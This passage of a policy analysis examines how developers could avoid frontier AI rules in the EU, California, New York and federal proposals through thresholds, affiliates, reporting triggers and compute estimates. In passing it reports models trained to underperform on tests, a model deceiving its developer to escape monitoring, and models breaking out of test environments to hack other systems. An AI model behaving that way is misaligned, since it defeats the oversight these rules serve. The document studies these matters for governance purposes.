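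Its answer to the first problem is weaker. Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, the Commission could still treat a company as a provider after a small but powerful modification. But the company would reply that it had relied on the published number, which would be a stronger defense than AT&T's reliance on its own reading of the calling-card rules.

Companies are already deciding which role they have under the Act. Endal and colleagues describe an IT firm that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 under its own brand. The firm changes only the instructions and lets the bots search client documents, so it concluded that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model. Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells AI agents to banks, obtained a legal opinion and regards itself as a distributor in its usual arrangement. Neither company altered the underlying model, and nothing suggests that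 either chose its design to escape the Act.

### Revenue limits and affiliates

Every frontier developer in California and New York has to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

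New York's law originally covered a company only if it had spent over $5 million on compute to train one frontier model and over $100 million on compute for all such models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version uses revenue instead. An investor-funded laboratory that spent $400 million on training frontier models and had $50 million in revenue would have been a large developer under the first version but is not under the amended one. The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. A company with revenue of $300 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 does not become a large developer until January 2029.

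Developers gain more from staying small in New York because the penalties in its AI law apply only to large frontier developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Both states count as an affiliate any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries. A laboratory that earns $50 million and belongs to a group earning $20 billion therefore counts as large. This closes a gap in the FCC's 2011 rules, under which a carrier could escape the definition of access stimulation if its owner also owned the conference company. But neither state defines control. If a cloud company owned 30 percent of a laboratory, supplied its chips and resold its models, the laboratory's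 status would depend on whether that amounted to control. New York makes large private developers list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of them. A laboratory that considers itself small doesn't file the list, so the state would have to investigate its owners some other way.

If a definition requires a firm to exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold, the firm can also escape by getting under either one, as carriers escaped the 2011 test by ending their revenue-sharing agreements. Reducing revenue is expensive. Suppose customers pay $900 million a year for a developer's models, and the developer starts selling through an independent reseller that keeps half. The developer's revenue falls to $450 million, which is under the limit, but it has given up the other $450 million. Compliance would cost far less. At 17 percent of the development budget, the highest of the AI Act estimates that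 Yew and colleagues cite, it would cost $17 million on a $100 million budget. The scheme makes sense only if the reseller returns most of the money in a form that doesn't count as revenue.

### When one company trains, another modifies and a third sells

Suppose company A trains a model, B modifies it and C sells a product built on it. Under the Commission's guidelines, A is the provider if it first supplies the model on the EU market. B also becomes a provider if it passes the one-third test, and C has whatever duties apply to the finished AI system. A company that hires someone else to train a model is still the provider if it puts the model on the market under its own name.

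If A supplies the model only outside the EU and C later brings it in as part of a product, A remains the provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market. If A has excluded it, the company that built the model into the product takes over the duties. So the Commission always has a provider to pursue, which the FCC lacked in 2019 when Wide Voice inserted an internet-voice company into its route. But an importer that takes over the duties may know little about how A trained the model, and a shell company could have too little money to pay a fine.

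American law applies to the companies that train models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers. The definition depends on how much compute each person has used. If company A uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and company B adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has passed the 10^26 threshold.

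The split could even happen inside one corporate group. Read literally, California's law adds up the revenue of affiliates but not their compute. New York defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which would let the state treat A and B as one developer, but California's definitions have no such clause.

Selling the whole model raises a similar problem. New York's original bill, as the State Senate published it, made a buyer of all rights in a frontier model responsible as its developer. The amended law has no such provision. The seller would have to publish a transparency report, because supplying the model to another company for its use counts as deployment. But the buyer, having trained nothing, could go on modifying and selling the model, and would become a frontier developer only if it used more than 10^26 operations of its own.

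If the duties fall only on the last company in the chain and are weak, its supplier could do less about safety. Researchers writing in Fast Company Middle East found this effect when they modelled a large AI supplier and a business that builds on its model. In some of their settings, well-chosen requirements on both made the product safer and left both firms better off.

### Open models and other exemptions

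The EU exempts developers of openly licensed models from documenting them for regulators and for companies that build on them, and from appointing an EU representative. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and California and New York have no equivalent exemption.

Yew and colleagues warned of "open-washing", in which a developer claims the exemption while keeping a model closed in practice, and noted that the Act did not define a free and open-source licence. The Commission set conditions for the exemption in July 2025. A licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use, forbids redistribution or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. The developer may not charge for the model, and generally may not collect users' personal data in return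 for access. It may sell optional support or a premium version, but the exemption does not cover the premium version. These conditions address most of the problem, but not the case of a developer that releases a model too expensive for anyone else to run.

Yew and colleagues describe several other forms of avoision. The table compares some of them with the present texts.

| Move | EU | California and New York |
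|---|---|---|
| Selling a general model as a narrow product | Little effect: the Commission looks at what the model can do | The developer could argue that it did not design the model for general output |
| Selling a high-risk tool, such as one for schools, as a general-purpose model | Unanswered: high-risk tools have stricter duties | No effect: compute and revenue decide |
| Describing commercial work as research | Unanswered: the Act does not clearly exclude commercial research | No general research exemption; New York exempts academic research at its universities |
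| Picking tests on which the model does badly, or training it to do badly | Could help a developer contest the presumption or avoid designation | No effect: neither law tests capability |
| Changing a model's instructions instead of retraining it | Uses no training compute, so it never reaches a third | Does not make a company a developer |

Yew and colleagues cite researchers who trained language models to underperform on selected tests. Above 10^25 operations, a developer could offer poor scores as evidence against the presumption, but the Commission would also consider the model's compute and other signs of its capability. Test results matter more below that threshold, where the Commission has to decide for itself whether a model belongs in the stricter class.

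### Designating a model below the number

The Commission makes that decision by designation, but a designated developer's duties start only when the Commission informs it. The FCC, by contrast, made Wide Voice repay charges it had already collected. A developer that passes 10^25 operations and fails to notify the Commission has the duties from the moment it passed the threshold, and the Commission can fine it.

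A developer whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after a refusal. It can escape designation sooner by replacing the model, because designation applies to a model and a new pretraining run counts as a new model. A developer that replaces its models every few months could be selling each new one before the Commission had finished examining it.

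### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would make the company the unit of regulation. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They call the wording illustrative and suggest that lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

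A rule based on a developer's total spending does not need to decide where one model ends and the next begins. It also avoids most of the disputes over synthetic data, abandoned runs and distillation. A covered developer could not escape its duties by releasing a smaller model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect lawmakers to update the trigger less often, since the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. They compare this approach with bank regulation, because banks' products change too quickly for regulators to approve each one the way they approve drugs.

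Some dangers are also not tied to a single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, overlook an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. If a rule were triggered by a model's dangerous abilities, a developer could also avoid it by not looking for those abilities.

The $1 billion spending threshold also has gaps. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million. A company could pay for nine such runs a year and stay under the threshold, whereas SB 53 covers it from the first. Distillation makes capable models even cheaper, and the best openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Ball and Ramakrishnan see excluding small companies as an advantage because it spares start-ups and directs scarce regulatory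 staff to the largest developers. That is reasonable while the greatest dangers appear first at the biggest companies, but less so once companies that spend less catch up.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that compute thresholds can subject equally capable models to different rules. A threshold based on company spending would do this even more often, since two firms could release equally capable models and only the one that spends more would have any duties.

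A developer that spends $1.8 billion on research might also split the work between two subsidiaries that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for covering closely related groups of companies, and an affiliate rule like California's would add the subsidiaries' spending together. A true separation, with different owners and no shared research, would produce two smaller developers, which is hard to call evasion. Relabelling is a more likely problem. A company near the line would gain little by cutting $100 million of useful research to avoid reporting duties, but it could, at almost no expense, reclassify the same amount as the cost of serving customers, especially if it uses the same chips for both.

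Company-level rules may also come from a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer with the force of law. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering one. The organisation would still need a test for which companies count as frontier developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to abolish rules on models, and thresholds for models and companies could work together. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. If lawmakers instead covered any developer that exceeded either a compute threshold or a research-spending threshold, a firm would have to stay below both to avoid the heavier duties. Those duties would then apply to a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. They would also apply to a company that spends billions on research but keeps every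 model just under 10^26 operations, though that company might reasonably object that none of its models is a frontier model under the law.

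## When the duty to report begins

An AI law can cover a developer for months before the developer has to report anything. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a model meant to use more than 10^26 operations, but it does not have to tell the state. Its first public document on the model is due when it lets outsiders use the model. A reporting trigger is the event that starts such a duty, and the developer usually decides when that event happens.

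The table lists the main triggers. The SB 53 wording is from the California Legislature's text, and the executive order's wording is from *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

| Event | Rule | What starts the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting to cross a threshold | EU AI Act | The model meets the threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks to notify the Commission |
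| Planning a model | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model | Continuing reports to the government |
| Starting a run | SB 53 | "initiated the training of" a frontier model | No notice due |
| Placing a model on the market | EU AI Act | First supplying it in the EU | Documentation ready by then |
| Releasing a new or substantially modified model | SB 53 | Making it "available to a third party" | "Before, or concurrently with" the release |
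| Using a model internally | SB 53, large developers | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Changing the safety framework | SB 53, large developers | A material modification | 30 days |
| An incident | SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

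New York's triggers for releases and internal use closely follow California's, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

### Before the threshold

The EU's two-week notice rule has the earliest trigger in force. The two weeks start once a company knows that a training run will pass 10^25 operations, as it does when it has reserved chips for a run of 3 × 10^25.

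A developer can lawfully delay the start of the two-week reporting period by leaving its training plans open. Suppose it pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and has not decided how much reinforcement learning will follow. If it decides six months later to add 4 × 10^24 operations, the planned total becomes 1.2 × 10^25 and the two weeks start with that decision. The Commission could use budgets and chip reservations to challenge the developer's account, if it knew to ask for them. Biden's order applied earlier, to companies "demonstrating an intent" to develop a covered model, though a company could have disputed what demonstrates intent.

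The duty to give notice also falls on the provider, the company that puts the model on the market. Yew and colleagues describe keeping a product off the EU market as one way to avoid the Act. A developer that plans to use a model only in its American offices could therefore argue that it need not give notice, and could supply the model to Europe later.

### Keeping a model inside the company

An internal model can still be dangerous, because someone can steal it or it can act against its developer's wishes. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition asked for models to be examined before companies deploy them internally or externally.

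*Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis that found the EU's AI Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. For general-purpose models, the Act's preamble excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If a laboratory's unreleased model writes much of the code for its public chatbot, the Commission could call that use essential to the product, but the laboratory could answer that its engineers would otherwise have written the code themselves.

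California's duty is easier to locate but leaves more to the developer. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If it has made no assessment, it has nothing to summarise. The developer writes its own safety framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages these risks and how it reviews assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The law does not define extensive use, so a developer could write that use by fewer than 500 employees is not extensive. It may also send the summaries on another schedule, such as yearly, if the state could regard that schedule as reasonable.

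Keeping a model internal used to be an expensive way to avoid a report, because the developer gave up the sales. It costs less if the model speeds up the company's own research. Triggers tied to release therefore do poorly on the control test. A developer that keeps a model internal benefits from using it without yet having to report, whereas the FCC's 2019 order made the carrier that chose a route pay for it.

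### Previews, experiments and small updates

A developer can't avoid reporting under SB 53 just by limiting a release to selected customers or calling it a preview. A model is deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and a single customer is a third party. The law makes an exception for access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. This exception clearly covers a security firm that spends a week trying to break the model. A preview for 200 paying companies is harder to classify, because they do real work with the model and also send back complaints that the developer uses to improve it. The law sets no limit on the number of testers or the length of a test, and has no presumption that paid access is deployment.

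Under the AI Act, a company can place a model on the market by supplying it free of charge, so a free preview in the EU can count as market placement.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 shows why the wording matters. Google offered the model to the public as "experimental" without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's tests and limits. It told critics that the card would follow when the model became generally available, and published one in April, about three weeks after the release. Google had promised governments and the public to be open about safety, but no law set a deadline for the card. Under SB 53, Google would now have to show that the main purpose of such a release was development or evaluation, which would be difficult for a model that anyone could use.

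Sometimes the government asks for a preview before a full release. OpenAI said that, at the US government's request, it had begun its GPT-5.6 launch with a small group of trusted partners whose identities the government knew. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes a July 8, 2026, Axios report that the administration had then cleared a broad launch. A limited release can therefore give a regulator time to examine a model before millions of people use it. A rule that made every preview as burdensome as a full release would discourage companies from offering previews.

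Large developers can also put off a report by making small updates, because California lets each of them decide which modifications are substantial enough to need one. Suppose a developer's framework requires a report when an update raises the model's score on a test of hacking skill by 10 points. Four updates of 8 points each would raise the score by 32 points without a report. If the developer had to compare each version with the last one it reported on, the second update would trigger a report, because the total gain would be 16 points.

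The July 2026 text of a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would take that choice away from companies. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, which the bill defines as significant changes in how the model "is deployed", such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. But a developer that retrained its model and served it through the same product could argue that the deployment had not changed.

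### Incidents

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and the developer can influence when it makes that discovery. If an engineer notices odd behaviour on March 1 and the company's investigators conclude on April 10 that it was a critical safety incident, the company could count from April 10 and report on April 25. If the 15 days ran from the engineer's observation, the report would be due on March 16. A company that monitors its models less closely will also discover fewer incidents.

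California's definition of a critical safety incident excludes many events that a regulator would want to know about. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and a loss of control counts only if it causes the same. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception clearly raises catastrophic risk.

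Representative Sara Jacobs complained in November that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs). A break-in of that kind would probably fall outside California's definition if it injured nobody, did limited damage and did not involve deceiving the developer. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

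The July FRONTIER text drops the injury condition, so stolen weights or a loss of control would be enough to trigger the duty to report. An earlier federal draft also didn't require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it left out models that deceive their developers. Without the injury condition, developers could no longer justify not reporting an incident by saying that no one was injured. But more would depend on how "loss of control" is defined, and a developer could describe a model that ignored an instruction as merely faulty.

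### Levels that a company sets for itself

SB 53 also has triggers that developers write themselves. Each large frontier developer publishes a framework with the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the precautions that follow. If a model crosses a threshold, the company may have to add safeguards before releasing it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus among regulators on requiring companies to implement and publish such frameworks.

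OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, led to an early dispute over this part of the law. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown that ability in tests. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified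 its intent in the model's safety report.

Critics did not accept that the wording was unclear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive test of autonomy and relying on proxies. *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) advertises the model's ability to take on long-running tasks, which is in tension with OpenAI's defence, although carrying out a long task for a user is not the same as operating independently over a long period.

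The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty appears to have followed, so the case doesn't settle what the framework required. It does show a weakness in California's rules, which include no procedure for asking the state to approve an interpretation beforehand. AT&T at least asked the FCC to rule on its calling cards, whereas OpenAI supplied its own interpretation on the day it released the model.

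The law only partly protects OpenAI's kind of argument. A developer is not liable for a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but this defence does not cover a failure to follow its own framework. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. As an invented example, if adding the safeguards delayed a model by three weeks, and the model would earn $5 million a week, the delay would cost $15 million, so a guaranteed fine of $1 million would not change the decision. Only damage to the company's reputation, or a state that counted many violations, could make waiting more profitable.

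A company can avoid a dispute over wording by changing the framework. SB 53 does not prohibit a developer from raising a capability level or weakening the safeguards attached to it. Because the developer has 30 days to publish a change, it could raise a level on May 1, release the model on May 2 and publish the new framework on May 31. The transparency report due at release must summarise the risk assessment, so it may reveal the change sooner. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirement as adopting a plan of one's choice, changing it as needed, and not violating it or lying about it.

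Companies should be able to propose these levels because they know their models best, and because tests for abilities such as autonomy are still so poor that a level fixed in a statute might be wrong within a year. But these reasons do not justify letting a weaker level take effect before anyone outside the company has seen it. The July FRONTIER text kept levels chosen by developers but added a yearly independent audit of whether large developers follow their frameworks. For the very largest developers, a licensed outside organisation would also judge whether the framework itself was adequate. That organisation could object to a level that an ordinary compliance audit would have to accept.

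### Approval and outside evaluators

The federal proposals differ most in what a developer must do before it uses or releases a model. The comparison below draws on Hashim and colleagues for every proposal except the OpenAI plan.

| Proposal | When the check happens | Who checks | Does keeping the model internal avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company | No |
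| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent organisations, with government approval required | Apparently yes |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Yearly | Independent auditors and licensed assessors | Not directly |
| OpenAI's proposal | Before release | A federal evaluation that cannot block the model | Yes |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | Outside auditors | Not directly |

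SAFE does better than the others on the removable-element test because it covers deployment that is "internal or external", so a developer can't avoid it by switching from one to the other. It would still need to define internal deployment, because researchers try out a model while training continues, and a developer could describe months of everyday staff use as testing. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost at once, but most of SAFE's other measures would take 18 months to start.

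A yearly audit does not depend on a release, so a developer gains little by postponing a release. The July FRONTIER text weakened this protection by defining a large developer as one with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A laboratory that kept its models internal and sold almost nothing would have escaped the audit however much it spent. Requiring either condition instead of both would prevent this, but it would also subject some companies that build ordinary products to audits.

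OpenAI's proposal has a different gap. If the federal testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a rule constrains developers only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the federal testing centre. Suppose five laboratories each release a model every two months, or 30 a year in total. If CAISI has two teams that each need a month per model, they can test 24, and six models would be released untested. If developers split big updates into several small ones, the queue would grow. OpenAI has a reason to want a firm deadline. Without one, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless product indefinitely, and a government could use the delay against a company it disliked.

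The administration already approves some releases in practice, as it did with GPT-5.6, and Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as formalising that approach. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the administration has not published its framework and that it is unclear which models the framework covers. This secrecy makes it hard for developers to structure their work to avoid the threshold, but it also prevents the public from telling whether a developer has crossed it or whether officials treat rivals alike.

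Companies accepted the accord in September 2026, and the administration's AI task force then set the December 31 deadline. A calendar date is hard to game because a company's decisions about its model can't change it. The commitment's weak point is that it is voluntary, so a company can leave.

### Early and late triggers

Suppose a developer knows on January 1 that its next model will pass both the EU and the American thresholds. Its staff start using the model widely on July 1, selected customers get it on September 1, and everyone else gets it on November 1. The table shows how much warning each trigger would give before the general release.

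| Trigger | Report or check due | Days before general release |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice of an expected crossing | January 15 | 290 |
| Testing before internal deployment, as in SAFE | July 1 | 123 |
| California transparency report, if the customer preview counts as deployment | September 1 | 61 |
| First California internal-use summary, on a quarterly schedule from July 1 | October 1 | 31 |
| California transparency report, if the preview counts as evaluation | November 1 | 0 |

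The 61-day gap between the two California transparency reports depends entirely on how the developer describes the preview, but the early notice does not.

Giving notice early takes the developer little extra work, because it has already estimated its compute to budget for the run. An early notice is also the least informative, because nobody can yet say what the model will be able to do, and some planned runs will fail or never start. A notice for a cancelled run is a false alarm, but it makes little work for the regulator if notice leads only to a file and a few questions. If notice led to a compulsory pause, false alarms would be much more burdensome, and developers would have a strong reason to keep their plans vague for as long as possible.

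A late trigger produces few false alarms and much better evidence, since the developer has finished its tests. But a regulator that receives the report on the day of release can only react, and if the developer has published the weights, no one can recall them. A duty to test before internal use falls between an early trigger and a late one. Developers with serious safety programmes already do much of this testing, but an outside evaluator would need access to a model the company regards as its most valuable secret, and waiting for the result could slow the company's research.

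A rule can combine these triggers. An early notice would let an agency like CAISI plan how many evaluators it will need in July, which would help with the capacity problem in OpenAI's proposal. It would also make the later triggers harder to avoid, because the regulator would already know about the model. If it had been notified in January, it could ask in December why it had received neither an internal-use summary nor a release report.

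## Who can check the reported numbers

Sprint could tell the FCC that Iowa accounted for 11 percent of its long-distance minutes because it had counted the minutes and paid the access charges on them. Most of the FCC's evidence on access stimulation came from companies that, like Sprint, paid these charges and had campaigned against the practice for a decade.

Long-distance carriers could also act without waiting for the FCC. By 2019, according to the FCC, they commonly withheld payment for stimulated calls. The local carrier then had to defend its bill to get its money. The FCC declined to forbid withholding, partly because some carriers' published terms allowed it. Its 2019 order also required access stimulators to declare their status in writing to the affected carriers as well as to the FCC, so a carrier with its own traffic data could notice a missing declaration.

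The developer holds the logs of its training runs, and no other company's bill depends on the total compute it reports. A cloud company that rents out the chips charges per chip per hour, so it earns the same whether its customer reports 9 × 10^24 operations or 1.1 × 10^25. It may also be reluctant to challenge the report of a customer it wants to keep.

A few outsiders have a weaker stake. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the EU's AI Office if they think its developer has broken the AI Act, but they can see only the model's answers, not its training. New York charges the cost of its oversight office to large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", so a company that wrongly stays out of that class raises the others' bills. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split it equally, one dropping out would raise each remaining developer's bill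 from $2 million to $2.5 million. The extra $500,000 is small for companies with revenue above $500 million, and none of the four could see the fifth's logs.

In New York and California, there may be no number to check. The New York State Senate's text lists what a transparency report must contain, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not training compute. California's list is similar. A developer that calculates its model's training compute as below 10^26 operations publishes nothing under these rules, and the state never sees the calculation. The EU requires more. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that providers of general-purpose models must document the compute, training time and energy they used, and supply the documents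 on request. Developers of open models without systemic risk are exempt.

### Estimating the total

The hardware method described earlier multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. Suppose a developer uses 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. The European Commission puts this chip's peak at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run would take 2.05 × 10^25 operations at full speed. Chips never sustain full speed, because they wait for data and for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent of peak speed as the usual range for language models.

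| Share of peak speed | Estimated compute | Above the EU's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 45% | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| 50% | 1.03 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.23 × 10^25 | Yes |

The answer changes at about 49 percent, and only the developer measures that share.

The other method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the developer counts only the active ones. If the run above trained 150 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10^24. The formula is fairly accurate when its inputs are right. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6 percent below a more detailed calculation. But outsiders can rarely use it, because developers guard model designs and data set sizes more closely than chip-hours.

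The same run therefore comes to 9 × 10^24 by one method and perhaps 1.03 × 10^25 by the other, and a developer could honestly arrive at either figure. With the Commission's 30 percent margin, the true total could be over the 10^25 threshold for any report above 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 ÷ 1.3), and under it for any report below 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 ÷ 0.7). Developers judge for themselves whether they are within the margin, so an estimate that turns out to be 50 percent too low is not automatically a breach.

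Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could ask for both estimates and compare them. However, honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they would treat only a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance, so the test would miss most disputes near a threshold. The regulator could also use electricity as a third estimate. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, the 30-day run would use about 5,800 megawatt-hours, which the regulator could compare with the energy figure in the developer's documents. Because the developer supplies all these inputs, comparing them can expose a careless report but not a consistently false one.

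### What outsiders can see

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to verify them. The table lists other possible sources of evidence.

| Source | What it can prove | Legal status in December 2026 | What the developer has to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
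| Cloud companies' records | The most compute a customer could have used | No duty to report in the EU, California or New York AI laws | Size and timing of its runs |
| Independent estimates | Who owns many of the chips, and a rough total for some models | Voluntary | Nothing beyond what is public |
| Chip sales records | How many chips a company bought | No register; export controls cover some sales | Its purchases |
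| Outside auditors | Whether a figure matches the logs, if the audit covers compute | Voluntary in the United States; a federal bill is pending | Whatever the auditor inspects |
| Evaluators inside companies | The total itself | Proposed in the SAFE discussion draft | Potentially its unreleased models and methods |
| Whistleblowers | That a run took place or a figure is false | Some protection in the EU and California | Whatever the person discloses |
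| Meters built into chips | The total itself | No requirement; the technology is unfinished | Little beyond the total |

A cloud company's invoice is the closest equivalent to a telephone bill. Cloud companies already record the type and number of chips, the hours and the network connections for billing. In the example, the record would show 8,000 chips for 30 days, which is enough to prove that the run took no more than 2.05 × 10^25 operations at that peak speed, but not whether it took more or less than 10^25. The record would be much more useful against a developer that rented ten times as many chip-hours and reported 9 × 10^24. Even a perfect record would include work that the counting rules leave out, such as safety tests.

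Software can also identify AI training from a cluster's power and network use. In one set of tests it was 95 percent accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

Biden's executive order came closest to using such records. It required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and required companies to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second. Running at half its peak speed, a cluster of that size would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 56 hours. A cluster one-tenth as large, with about 10,000 H100 chips, was too small to report but would reach the threshold in 23 days. The order's revocation in January 2025 ended both requirements.

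*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a narrower proposal by Egan and Heim, in which a cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This would largely preserve customers' confidentiality, but it would miss developers that own their chips and provide only weak evidence where the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group. The EU's reach is also limited, since about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm its figure. This would help honest developers near the threshold but would not expose dishonest ones, since they would not ask. Training spread across several sites also weakens any rule that depends on detecting a single large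 cluster.

Independent researchers work from public documents, sales figures and satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI also located the buildings that house 3 million chips, about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large, visible sites. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough power for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

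A facility at that limit could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in 23 days, as calculated above, but would need more than seven months to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Leading training runs usually last two to four months, so satellites are better suited to enforcing the American threshold than the EU's. For either threshold, satellites can show where chips are but not what the chips compute, and sales records have the same limitation.

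Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating the compute a model probably needed from its test scores, as a spot check on models reported far below the threshold. Distillation makes this unreliable, because a distilled model can score well with few counted operations. A surprisingly high score would be a reason to question the developer, but would not prove that the reported figure was false.

Auditors and resident evaluators could inspect the logs directly, but the American proposals send them only to companies that already count as covered. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. A developer belongs to this class only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. One that wrongly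 reports a lower total would therefore not hire the auditor who might correct it. Even when an audit takes place, it would examine whether the company follows its safety framework, which need not involve its compute figures.

The Commission can approach a developer that has not declared itself. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce its demands for documents and its right to evaluate general-purpose models, and it must protect the trade secrets it sees. An amendment to the Act that took effect in July also lets the AI Office carry out inspections and appoint external experts when it supervises certain AI systems, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that these include systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a company runs on its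 own model. The new powers concern systems, so a developer could dispute whether they extend to the underlying model's training logs.

Employees may be the only people who can expose a run that the company never declared, or false figures that are consistent with one another. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California bars frontier developers from preventing certain employees from disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of its AI law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, although contractors may run some of the machines. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. It lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its oversight office, but a wrong compute total does not count as one.

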